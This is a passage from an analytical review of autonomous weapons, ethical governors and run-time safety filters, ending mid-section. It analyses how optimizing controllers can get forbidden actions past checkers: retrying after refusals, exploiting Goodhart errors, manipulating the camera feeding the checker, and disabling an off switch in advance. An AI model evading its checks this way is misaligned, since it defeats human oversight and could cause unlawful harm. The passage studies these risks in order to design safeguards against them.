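Even with perfect recognition, someone would have to turn the laws of war into tests. In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy at West Point argues that supporters of autonomous weapons underestimate this task. Schieman accepts Arkin's starting point, that a weapon must at least be able to follow the law, and then identifies three difficulties.

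Rules range from exact instructions, such as "if the value is 1, write 0", to broad duties, such as treating people with respect. A broad duty applies to countless situations but specifies almost nothing about what to do in any of them. The laws of war fall between these extremes, and some forbid actions while others permit them.

The key words in these legal rules are also vague. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians in operations at sea or in the air. Depending on how "reasonable" is interpreted, this rule can be very strict or restrict hardly anything.

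Finally, rules depend on other rules, so someone who knows only one can misjudge what is allowed. A 1907 convention forbids killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers generally interpret as a ban on assassination, although the sentence doesn't mention it. The Geneva Conventions protect marked medical vehicles, but rules of engagement in counter-insurgency campaigns have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be carrying the wounded, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons.

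Schieman concludes that building a law-following weapon is much more ambitious than it looks, and leaves open whether engineers will succeed. The best objection, which Schieman raises and partly sympathizes with, is that a weapon needs only to comply with the law. If it never attacks civilians, it hardly matters whether it understands why it shouldn't. Schieman answers that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct would learn only something close to the rule against targeting civilians, perhaps with exceptions that nobody could see. It might also fail in situations unlike its examples.

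The second worry has weakened since early 2024, as language models have become much better at applying general instructions to new cases. The first is still serious, and it can apply even to an ethical governor, whose prohibitions are explicit and written without exceptions. In practice, "never fire at a civilian" becomes "never fire at anything the classifier labels a civilian", and if the classifier learned from examples, its labels bring hidden exceptions into the rule.

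### Relevance, complexity and hacking

Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, attacks the governor from another direction. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To predict what an attack will do, a governor must pick out the relevant facts from an endless supply of irrelevant ones.
2. It must also represent those facts correctly, for example by telling a civilian from a disguised fighter.
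3. Only enormously complex software could do both.
4. Complex software has more bugs, and hackers can exploit some of them.
5. Hijacked weapons would do more harm than soldiers who break the law.

The first premise is the frame problem, which Klincewicz illustrates with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch its battery from a room. It pulls out the wagon carrying the battery but overlooks a bomb on the same wagon. Engineers then build a robot that works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb also destroys a third robot, which spends its time identifying things it can ignore. A governor with this problem would either act rashly or never finish its calculations.

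Klincewicz finds both problems hidden in Arkin's convoy demonstration. The scenario starts after the aircraft has "encountered and discriminated" the convoy, and a nearby taxi is already "clearly identifiable", so the difficult work of identification is assumed to be done.

Dennett's robots reason by explicit deduction. In 2015 Klincewicz described sophisticated programs that work by statistical association as a promise for the future. Such programs are now the usual way to build capable systems, so the frame problem is less of an obstacle. But these systems are huge, which strengthens the argument's premise about complexity. The last premise is the weakest, and Klincewicz concedes in a note that the comparison of risks needs a more rigorous defence.

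A separate checker can be simple even when the weapon's controller is complex. For a limit on altitude or position, the designer decides in advance which facts are relevant, so the checker can be small enough to prove correct. An attacker who hijacked the controller would still be bound by that limit unless they could also reach the checker or falsify its sensors. The protection is much weaker for a rule such as "fire only at combatants", because the small checker then depends on a large recognition program that an attacker might corrupt.

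Klincewicz considers cutting the radio link, which would shut out most hackers but also prevent anyone from intervening. The result would be a fire-and-forget weapon suited to stable, predictable places such as open desert or water.

### Weighing harm against advantage

Proportionality is the hardest of these limits for a machine to check. Software might roughly estimate the civilian harm by detecting people and buildings within a weapon's blast radius, but the military advantage it must be weighed against depends on things that no sensor on the weapon can detect.

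Sparrow lists some of the questions about an attack: what destroying the target is meant to achieve, whether there is another way to attack it, what happens if the attack waits, and whether the force could reach its objective by other means. Answering them requires knowing where both sides' forces are, how the enemy will react and what the wider strategy is. Sparrow doubts that any computer could do this without something like human-level general intelligence.

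A more intelligent machine would not fully solve the problem of judging proportionality, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Engineers can test a classifier against photographs whose contents they know. To test a machine's proportionality judgments, they would have to compare its answers with those of commanders or lawyers, who may disagree. In many cases there is no agreed answer from which to calculate an error rate.

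There is also a legal objection. Trumbull writes that the duties to make these assessments apply to humans, who can't delegate them to machines. The law requires a reasonable, good-faith assessment based on the information available, not certainty, and it is hard to say what good faith would mean for a program. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of attempts to program ethics into machines, praises constraints for the mathematical certainty they offer when someone can state them precisely. But it finds that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response is proportional.

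Arkin's prototype doesn't really contradict this, because its limit on damage depends on the target's priority, from 1 to 5, which is supplied with the mission. That priority is a human judgment about military advantage, and it can become outdated just as a list of buildings can. Suppose planners give an enemy radar priority 4 at dawn because they plan to send bombers past it at noon, then cancel the raid at ten o'clock. The weapon's sensors detect no change in the radar, so it may still destroy the radar even if that causes a medium level of collateral damage.

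A designer can avoid the need to weigh civilian harm against military advantage by setting a stricter limit, such as "do not fire if any civilian may be within the blast radius", so that the weapon fires only when no civilian harm is expected. The other legal rules still apply. The checker then has to detect people, which is difficult but testable. The limit also blocks some lawful attacks, and an enemy who learns of it has a reason to keep its guns near civilians.

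### Better than soldiers, or cautious enough

Arkin answers most of these objections by arguing that machines should be compared with human soldiers, not held to perfection. Soldiers also misidentify targets and misjudge proportionality, and some commit crimes. Arkin cites a US Army survey of soldiers back from Iraq that found disturbing attitudes toward civilians, including tolerance of abuse and torture. If a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, he argues, more civilians will die if armies refuse to use it.

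Sparrow objects that this counts only the number of deaths. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants is not excused because others typically kill three. This seems right about negligence, but it is less clear that every foreseeable machine error is negligent. Armies already use artillery that they know will sometimes miss, and Trumbull explains that the law does not hold them strictly liable for every civilian death.

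Arkin's standard is hard to apply in practice because of the evidence it requires. A survey of attitudes does not provide an error rate, and a fair comparison would need soldiers and machines to face the same situations. It would also have to count total harm. A soldier who wrongly fires in 2% of 100 encounters makes 2 mistakes, while a cheap drone fleet that wrongly fires in 1% of 1,000 encounters makes 10.

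Conservative thresholds are a more modest response. Suppose that raising the required certainty cuts the detection rate from 95% to 70% and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.05%. Among the 1,000 objects, the weapon now finds 7 of the 10 targets and makes about 0.5 false identifications, more than nine fewer than before. Since holding fire is often a safe fallback, this trade-off may be worthwhile.

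Raising the confidence threshold prevents only errors where the software is unsure. Sparrow mentions retired tanks placed in playgrounds for children to climb on, which a good classifier would be almost certain are tanks. An unconscious soldier may look just like one lying in ambush, and a sinking warship may have the same radar profile as one still able to fight. Attacking any of these targets would be unlawful even if the classifier labelled it correctly.

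A weapon could be designed to refer difficult cases to a person. Sparrow doubts this too, arguing that a machine that can't make ethical judgments can't recognize which cases are difficult. That is too pessimistic if the test for referral is crude. A rule such as "ask the operator if anyone unarmed is within 300 metres" can be applied without ethical judgment, though it would refer many easy cases and would still miss the tank in the playground when nobody is there.

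Restricting where the weapon operates helps more. In a stretch of ocean where half the contacts are enemy submarines, the software with the 1% false-alarm rate would be right 99% of the time, and there would be few civilians to harm. Sparrow accepts that people might be able to guarantee in advance that destroying any military object in such a setting would be justified, though recognizing surrender and disabled enemies would remain difficult. *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons* concludes more optimistically that experienced operators with suitable control measures could use these weapons to improve on present conduct. In both cases, people make many of the legal judgments before launch.

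### Scoring a weapon before it goes to war

The US research agency DARPA is trying to make that earlier judgment measurable. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited proposals for tests of how ethically demanding a mission is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to perform it. DARPA modelled this on the technology readiness level, a scale engineers have used since the 1970s to grade how mature an invention is. It planned two phases over 24 months and excluded the development of weapons or their algorithms. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible" when DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December.

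Lockheed Martin holds one of the contracts, and two of its staff worked with Arkin on a scoring method. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, presented the method in August 2025 at the IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's *Workshop on Ethical Considerations in Robotics and Automation*. The method starts with the claim that a weapon acts ethically and divides it into smaller claims until a test can support each one. The top layer consists of the Defense Department's five principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

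The weapon gets a number for each principle. A 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and a 1 means minimal legal compliance as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that baseline. An optional letter marks conduct beyond what the law requires, such as an A for deliberately minimizing civilian harm. The score combines the difficulty of the mission, the weapon's documented capabilities and its behaviour in many simulated variants of the mission.

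This has advantages over a governor that judges proportionality in flight. A lawyer can spend days on a case and consult colleagues, and hundreds of simulated variants would be far more informative than the two runs of the 2009 prototype. It is less clear what a 20% improvement on legality would mean. Arkin and colleagues report no scores for any weapon and say the structure of claims is still under development.

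Their example is also the convoy scenario from 2009. It still begins after the aircraft has "encountered and discriminated" the convoy, the wording Klincewicz criticized ten years earlier. The new method is meant to record how well the weapon senses its targets. But DARPA says it aims to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations rather than how well they recognize objects, and it acknowledges that synthetic data can't fully reproduce what real sensors pick up. If the false-alarm rate rose from 1% in simulation to 2% in the field, the weapon in the thousand-object example would make about 20 false identifications alongside its 9.5 correct ones.

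A readiness level also applies only to a particular use of a weapon. A good score for attacking convoys on an empty desert road would be poor evidence of how the same weapon would perform in a market town, where lawful targets are rarer and mistakes kill more people. Someone would have to stop a commander from moving the weapon to the town without a new assessment.

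## Does a boundary limit the search inside it?

A checker that wrongly approves one forbidden strike in a hundred may do little harm if the controller proposes such strikes rarely and more or less at random. People who hold the enclosed-search view doubt that a capable controller will behave like that. Their argument has four premises:

1. The controller maximizes an open-ended objective, such as the probability that a convoy gets through.
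2. The constraint layer removes some actions but leaves that objective unchanged.
3. The encoded limits only approximate what the law and the commander would permit.
4. A stronger search finds more of the gaps in that approximation.

If all four premises hold, every improvement in the controller puts more pressure on the layer, even if nobody changes the layer. The machine doesn't have to resent its limits or know that it is evading them. But the argument needs all four premises, so it no longer applies if a designer can make one of them false.

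The first premise is the easiest to deny, but it holds for most delegated objectives as people would naturally write them. A designer can write them differently, and some controllers don't fit the premise at all. A human pilot doesn't maximize anything very consistently, and a controller that only carries out a fixed rule has nothing to maximize. The patrol drone's objective is bounded, because a probability can't exceed 1 and the order ends when the convoy has passed. But a plan that raises the convoy's chances from 0.95 to 0.96 still scores higher, so further search can improve the score. An order such as "Keep this sector free of hostile drones" has no end point.

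Many engineers deliberately build systems that fit the second premise. In *FAITH* (2026), a method for training robots with a learned filter, the filter changes the robot's actions but the task score contains no safety term. The controller's behaviour can still improve a great deal while its objective stays the same. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. If it proposes a forbidden action, it earns only what the filter's substitute earns, so it may well stop proposing that action.

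### The perfect filter

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, worked out what such a controller ends up doing in the ideal case. They start from a set of failure states that the system must never enter, and take the largest possible safe set. An action is safe if every state it might lead to is in that set. A perfect filter, *φ*, has two properties:

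- Whatever the controller proposes, *φ* outputs a safe action.
- If the proposal is already safe, *φ* leaves it alone.

If the controller trains and operates with the same perfect filter, the theorem guarantees that the system never leaves the safe set, even early in training when the controller performs poorly. Under the usual technical conditions, learning algorithms that would settle on a good strategy without the filter still do so with it. The best strategy with the filter performs exactly as well as the best strategy that never takes an unsafe action.

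The proof of that last part is short. Let *r* be the immediate reward, *V* the long-run value of a state, *s′* the next state and *γ* a discount on the future, between 0 and 1. A controller behind the filter picks the proposal *a* that achieves

max over all *a* of { *r*(*s*, *φ*(*s*, *a*)) + *γ* E[*V*(*s′*)] }.

The filter turns every proposal into a safe action, and the controller can get any safe action it wants by proposing it. The maximum is therefore the same as

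max over safe *a* of { *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* E[*V*(*s′*)] }.

The same equation defines the best achievable value in both problems, and it has only one solution, so the two values are equal in every state.

The theorem assumes that the system starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment, the rewards and the filter don't change over time. It also assumes that a perfect filter exists, which is a strong assumption. Oh and colleagues note that the exact method of computing one doesn't scale beyond about six continuous dimensions, and their test tasks had at least 40.

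They therefore tested two approximations on a simulated car. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the other, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible without crossing a wall. The better filter simulated each proposed action, followed by a learned fallback, for up to 100 steps and allowed the action only if the car could come to a stop. It recorded no violations in five training runs of each task. The other filter, which needed less computation, used a neural network to predict whether the car was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than two standard methods that used no filter. Controllers trained with either filter matched or beat the final scores of those methods. On the circle task, the simulation filter also sped up learning, probably because the car spent less time crashing.

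Both sides can use this result. It supports the rule-bound view by showing that a perfect filter is enough to enforce its limit. The guarantee covers any sequence of proposals, so a more capable controller is no better at getting past the filter than a less capable one. The third premise is false in this case, and a stronger search has no gaps to find. Proof-checking software is another such case. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that a proof checker never passes a wrong proof, so a model can keep generating attempts until one passes.

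On the enclosed-search view, the controller still optimizes fully inside the limit. Behind a perfect filter, the patrol drone's best strategy might be to strike the pickup truck the moment the truck is 300 metres from the clinic. The drone might first fly low over the truck to frighten the driver past that distance. It would keep using weapons as long as each use improved the convoy's chances even slightly. A cautious officer would want a safety margin, but a perfect filter can't add one, because its second property is that it never blocks a safe action. Designers can use a stricter filter and keep the safety guarantee, but the controller may then perform worse than the best safe strategy.

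Whether an aggressive search inside a limit matters depends on how much the limit leaves out. A minimum height keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground however aggressively it flies above that height, but a strike that meets the drone's three numerical tests may still be unlawful.

War also breaks the assumption that the environment doesn't change, since enemies adapt. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the theorem to contests between two robots. A perfect filter keeps its own robot safe whatever the opponent does. The paper also proves that the opponent can't exploit the robot's best strategy, but only if the opponent keeps to safe actions too, which an enemy may not do. In a simulated game between robot dogs with a learned filter, 90% of episodes were free of violations. The learned filter in *FAITH* also only approximates the ideal one, so the paper's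 theoretical result doesn't guarantee anything about the robot that uses it.

### Asking again after a refusal

When Arkin's governor rejects a proposal, it reports the broken constraint and the planner looks for another way to attack. This is useful if the next plan is lawful. But suppose the most valuable plans are all forbidden, and the checker has an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing each one. The planner proposes them in order of value until the checker approves something. The chance that at least one of *n* forbidden plans gets through is

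1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 10% for 10 plans and 63% for 100.

The planner follows its instructions with no intent to evade the checker, but after each refusal it tries another candidate, until the checker wrongly approves one. A checker that is 100 times better, with an error rate of 0.01%, lowers the risk across 100 plans to 1%. A planner that produces 1,000 plans a second would still reach a 63% risk in ten seconds.

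This calculation is weakest in assuming independence. Similar plans tend to get the same verdict, so checking the hundredth variation on a strike may give the planner no new information. If the checker makes no mistakes in nine situations out of ten but wrongly passes 10% of forbidden plans in the tenth, perhaps because of glare, its average error rate is still 1%.

| Forbidden plans proposed | Independent errors | Errors confined to a tenth of situations |
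|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 10% |

If errors cluster, the risk stops rising at 10% however many plans the drone tries. Real errors do cluster. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Clustering is therefore a good objection to the 63% figure, but it limits the risk much less for a drone that can choose its situation than for one that has to take situations as they come. If glare causes the mistakes and the drone can fly to where the glare is, the 10% ceiling no longer applies.

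An approval that follows a long run of refusals deserves less trust than an approval of the first proposal would have. Repeated refusals suggest that few of the proposals are lawful, and as with rare targets, this makes the checker's approvals less reliable. If the checker passes every lawful proposal and 1% of unlawful ones, about 1% of its approvals are wrong when half of the proposals are lawful. When one in a hundred is lawful, about 50% of its approvals are wrong.

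*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in language models that solve mathematics problems. Human experts re-examined answers that an automatic checker had passed. They judged 28% of these answers wrong when the model had needed two attempts to pass, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Judgments by language models showed the same trend but identified far fewer of the errors.

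The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues charged a penalty for each wrong program that passed its tests and looked for the number of attempts that gave the best overall result. The best number was often below ten, even when the attempts themselves carried no penalty. For weak models and high penalties, it could be zero. A governor that allowed three proposals per target before it called an operator would keep the risk in the independent case to about 3%. It would sometimes stop just before the planner would have proposed a lawful plan, but that is acceptable when holding fire is safe.

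### Better controllers and the same checker

So far, a stronger search has meant only a longer one. The fourth premise also covers a controller whose forbidden proposals are individually more convincing, and the best evidence on this case comes from software. Iyengar compared 17 language models on a set of programming problems. Of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, 1.5% passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o, a much stronger one. The tests were the same, so the difference came from the kind of mistakes the models made.

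Stroebl and colleagues found that among programs that passed, those from weaker models were more often wrong. This and the previous result can both be true, because a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to detect but also much rarer. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90% (invented figures), and their wrong programs pass at Iyengar's two rates. Out of 1,000 attempts, the weak model produces 100 correct programs and about 14 wrong ones that pass, so 12% of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model produces 900 correct programs and 31 wrong ones that pass, so 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

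This result is encouraging for programmers, but it doesn't obviously transfer to weapons. Developers train language models to write correct programs, so wrong programs become rarer as the models improve. The patrol drone's designers train its controller to protect the convoy and rely on the checker to enforce the law. There is no particular reason to expect a controller that gets better at protecting convoys to propose fewer unlawful strikes, except where the checker refuses them. In the worst case, its unlawful proposals would become more convincing without becoming rarer.

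Iyengar also found a partial fix for checkers that give a score. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed the stronger generator's wrong answers more often than the weaker one's. Iyengar then adjusted each threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, and the number fell to 9 of 19, which is what chance would produce. Much of the added risk from a stronger generator therefore came from not updating the threshold.

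For weapons, this removes one advantage of run-time assurance, that engineers can replace the controller without verifying the layer again. After each controller update, someone would have to collect the new controller's proposals, label them correctly and set the recognition threshold again. A plain pass-or-fail test has no threshold to adjust.

### What fifty metres would buy

Economists measure the pressure against a limit by its shadow price, which is how much the best achievable score would rise if the limit loosened by one unit. If *V*(*b*) is the best score achievable under a limit *b*, the shadow price is the slope, d*V*/d*b*.

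In the convoy example, cutting the protected radius from 300 metres to 250 would permit the strike on the truck, which would raise the convoy's chance of getting through from 0.80 to 0.95. That is a gain of 0.15, or an average of 0.003 per metre. Cutting the radius by another 50 metres would add nothing, because there is no second gun. If the truck drives off, even the first 50-metre cut would add nothing, and the shadow price would fall to zero.

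Some training methods estimate a limit's shadow price, which is the gain from loosening the limit slightly. Wu and colleagues tested one that sets a budget for safety violations and enforces it through a penalty with an adjustable weight. In theory, the weight rises while the controller exceeds the budget and settles at the shadow price. A filter doesn't calculate a shadow price, but its limit still has one, and anyone who can loosen the limit could gain that much by doing so, including a commander who has lost trucks.

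A more capable controller can raise or lower the value of the 50 metres. If the drone would hit the truck only half the time, permission to strike raises the convoy's chances from 0.80 to 0.875, so the 50 metres are worth 0.075. Better aim doubles that to 0.15. But a controller that plans better might find that the convoy can wait behind a ridge until the truck leaves, which gives it a chance of 0.93 without a shot. Permission to strike then adds only 0.02.

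This is a strong objection to the argument's conclusion, because greater capability raises the pressure only if it increases the value of forbidden actions faster than it provides permitted substitutes. Designers have some control over that balance. A looser rule is less useful for a drone that can warn the convoy, ask it to wait or lay smoke than for one that can only shoot.

### Finding errors and causing them

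A controller can get a forbidden strike approved by coming across a case that the checker misclassifies, or by changing the checker's inputs so that it misclassifies the case. The literature on Goodhart's law covers both routes. The law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that training on an imperfect score typically improves real performance at first, then makes it worse.

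*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, following work by Manheim and Garrabrant. Applied to the drone's recognition score, they look like this:

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | On the convoy road |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores owe something to luck | Of 50 views of a truck, the highest-scoring one exaggerates how hostile it looks |
| Extremal | The search leaves the range in which the measure works | The drone looks from a steep angle that no test picture covered |
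| Causal | The search produces a sign of the goal without the goal | A low pass makes a farmer speed away, as gunmen tend to |
| Adversarial | Someone or something manipulates the measure | The controller learns to confuse the camera |

In the regressional and extremal cases, the controller selects errors that already exist, whereas in the examples of the low pass and the confused camera, it changes the evidence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured how far training on a flawed score can go wrong, did not study adversarial manipulation because its models were too weak for it. The paper warned that its formulas might fail for stronger models.

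Selection isn't always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the real goal and *ξ* the error. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, *G* keeps rising as someone selects for ever higher *M*, a case they call benign. With variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation between goal and error, each 10 extra points of *M* come with about 8 more points of *G*.

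The outcome can be much worse if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but common enough to matter. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the goal's expected value falls to a quarter of its previous value each time the required score doubles, because the highest scores come almost entirely from error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which stronger optimization stays useful as long as the goal has a heavier tail than the error.

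This is the best objection to the fourth premise, because it shows that a harder search can keep producing better results even when the measure is imperfect. It works well for position. Satellite navigation errors are usually small, so a drone that flies right up to its boundary needs only a slightly wider margin, although spoofing can cause rare, large errors. The objection is weaker for recognition, because a classifier may give a retired tank in a playground a nearly perfect score. But the drone needs a recognition score of only 0.90, so it gains nothing by moving from a view that scores 0.91 to one that scores 0.99. Using the score as a threshold is therefore safer than using it as a target, although the controller still picks the most valuable strike among those that pass.

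A controller can influence its checker only if there is a path from the controller's actions to the checker's inputs; the existence of errors is not enough. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) find such paths by drawing the decision, the facts it affects and the final score as points joined by arrows. The diagram shows which facts the agent might have an incentive to control, and so which ones need protection. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) tightened the definition of such an incentive, because the earlier one also counted events the agent couldn't bring about.

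For the patrol drone, one path runs like this:

flight path → viewing angle → recognition score → permission → strike → convoy's survival.

The drone has an incentive to influence the recognition score because its flight path affects the score, and the score affects permission. The list of protected sites also affects permission, but if the controller can't edit the list, the drone's actions can't affect it, so the drone has no incentive to try. An agent also has no incentive to control a variable that doesn't affect its reward, as *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) illustrates with an example.

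Designers can't stop a drone's flight path from affecting its viewing angle, but they could make permission depend on a second camera on another aircraft. That would also guard against the shared errors that *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns about, in which one corrupted camera misleads both the planner and the filter.

Whether a learning controller acts on such an incentive depends partly on how it learns. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose supervisors sometimes override them. An agent can steer towards situations where the checks are weaker, for example by disabling its off switch in advance, or choose actions or a way of operating that won't trigger the check. Evolution strategies, which compare whole strategies by their total reward, can produce both behaviours. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the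 value of each action separately, produces neither. It learns as if the overrides didn't exist and keeps proposing the forbidden action.

This weakens the first premise, because it means that learning systems don't always maximize what they actually achieve. Langlois and Everitt arguably prefer agents that are oblivious to overrides, because their faults are at least visible to the supervisor. But Q-learning ignores overrides only when its records contain the action that the machine carried out. If they contain the action that the controller proposed, the controller treats the override as part of the environment and learns to plan around it. Oh and colleagues train their controllers the second way. This is harmless if the filter is perfect, but if it isn't, the controller can learn the filter's mistakes along with its rules.

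### Running totals

Nearly all the checks described so far judge one action at a time, so a series of acceptable strikes can add up to an unacceptable result. Suppose a checker allows any strike expected to kill at most 0.2 civilians. Twenty strikes at that limit would be expected to kill 4. A checker that limited total expected deaths to 1 would add up the estimates and stop after five strikes.

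*Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of ethical governors and most safety filters. It proposes a supervisor that keeps a running total of how far a system has deviated from its norms and corrects each action slightly to keep the total down. But its formula assigns zero deviation to any action that satisfies every norm, so twenty strikes at exactly 0.2 would add nothing to the total. A harm budget has to count all the expected harm, including the harm that each individual check allows.

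The limit should also apply to each mission, not to an average across missions. Oh and colleagues object to methods that restrict only the expected total cost, since these allow rare disasters. An average of 0.1 civilian deaths per mission could mean ten deaths on one mission in a hundred and none on the rest. Wu and colleagues add that a controller may stay within such a limit against the opponents it trained with but exceed it against a new one.

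A harm budget weakens the third premise because it brings the encoded limits closer to what a commander would permit over a whole patrol. But it works only if the estimates it adds up are accurate. If the software underestimates the harm from every strike by half, the real total can reach twice the budget.

Limits on munitions and time don't rely on such estimates, and they weaken the fourth premise. A drone with four missiles can carry out at most four strikes that the checker wrongly approved, however many of the checker's errors its planner finds. A time limit or a cap on proposals reduces the number of plans the planner can try.

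However, a maximizer may use up a munitions budget for no good reason. Suppose the drone's authority expires at 14:00. At noon, a missile is well worth saving because a better target may appear later. At 13:55, an unused missile has almost no future value to the controller, so a target it sensibly ignored at noon becomes worth a shot. Arkin's requirement of a written obligation for each strike would help, as would a fixed penalty for every missile fired.

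### Stopping at enough

The first premise fails if the controller stops searching once it reaches a set level of the objective. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. The patrol drone could be ordered to give the convoy at least a 0.90 chance of getting through. If waiting behind the ridge gives the convoy a 0.93 chance, the controller can stop searching. The strike would raise the chance to 0.95, but the extra 0.02 has no value under this objective. The shadow price of the protected radius is therefore zero, and the planner gains nothing by proposing the strike or variations on it.

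This seems the most direct answer to the enclosed-search view, because it changes what the controller is looking for instead of blocking what it finds. But it works only when a permitted plan reaches the required level. If there is no ridge and the best lawful option gives 0.80, only the strike reaches that level, and the controller's objective favors finding a way past the checker as much as a maximizer's would. The order therefore has to specify what to do when no permitted plan is sufficient, such as reporting the shortfall and leaving the decision to the convoy's commander.

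A satisficing controller also doesn't necessarily choose the plan that uses the least force. If the strike and the ridge both exceed 0.90, it may accept whichever it considers first, so the designers have to add a preference for less force. Somebody also has to choose the level. At 0.90 the drone can leave the truck alone, but a commander who asks for 0.95 makes the strike necessary again without changing any of the checker's limits.

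## What learning controllers do when trained with a safety filter

Researchers can test whether a controller has learned the limits that a safety filter enforces by training it with the filter on, then switching the filter off and measuring how its safety and success change. A controller that is safe and successful only while the filter is on is dependent on the filter. It has learned to propose actions that turn out well after the filter corrects them, and it may do badly without those corrections.

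A controller that has learned the limits gives the weapon a second safeguard besides the filter, although the two may share sensors and errors. If the controller depends on the filter to stay within the limits, the filter is the only safeguard.

### Switching the filter off

In the main early study, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 controllers, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, run-time assurance (RTA) layer and training method. The ten controllers for each combination differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting values and the actions it happens to try.

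One task was to balance a pendulum, and the others were to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s. The RTA layer enforced a speed limit that got stricter as the distance shrank. In some runs, the researchers subtracted a small penalty from the reward whenever the layer intervened.

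The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded for PPO, a common learning algorithm, with a Simplex layer that looks ahead:

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Layer on | Layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2D docking | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

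Removing the safety filter after training made no difference to the pendulum controllers, which never triggered it. Removing it cut the success rate by almost two-thirds for 2D docking controllers trained without a penalty, but did not reduce it for 3D docking controllers trained with one.

Success rates can also hide a controller's dependence on the safety filter. The 2D controllers trained without a penalty, using a Simplex layer with a safe set worked out in advance, docked successfully in 85% of attempts with the layer and 83% without it. But without the layer, they were speeding for most of the way, breaking a limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average attempt. Controllers trained with the penalty broke a limit on about one step per attempt.

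The layer didn't necessarily cause the speeding. Controllers trained with neither a layer nor a penalty broke the limits on about half their steps, because their reward included no incentive to slow down. A filter can keep a controller within a limit throughout training without the controller learning to stay within it on its own.

### Why the seed matters

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with RTA always risks making the controller dependent on it, and that chance determines whether this happens. With the same training method, some random seeds produced dependent controllers and others did not.

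A likely reason is that both kinds of controller earn the same reward. Under a Simplex layer, the backup's command replaces every unsafe request, so a controller that requests full thrust at the speed limit earns the same reward as one that requests the backup's command itself. Training therefore doesn't favor the careful request, and the controller's habit depends on its starting values and early trials.

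Even a tiny penalty can break this tie. In the docking tasks, controllers lost a thousandth of a point for each step with an intervention and earned a full point for docking. The penalty cut interventions from 242 per attempt to about one for the 2D controllers whose layer used the precomputed safe set. It worked less well with the look-ahead layer, where success still fell from 0.73 to 0.46.

An average also doesn't show how failures are spread across controllers. A success rate of 0.34 could describe ten controllers that each succeed about a third of the time, or three that nearly always succeed and seven that nearly always fail. An air force would probably train one controller and copy it to every drone, so a training run with a bad random seed would affect the whole fleet.

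The controllers' dependence on the layer also varied with what the training records contained. In one variant, the records contained the command the layer carried out instead of the one the controller proposed. PPO controllers trained this way kept the pendulum upright for all 200 steps with the layer on, but only about 65 with it off. In 2D docking with the precomputed safe set, they never succeeded.

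*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, nevertheless recommends training the critic, the part that estimates how good an action is, on the executed action. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) offers a way to reconcile the two approaches. Algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from their current policy's actions, need the proposed action in their records, while algorithms that can learn from other policies' actions can use either.

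### How much a penalty can do

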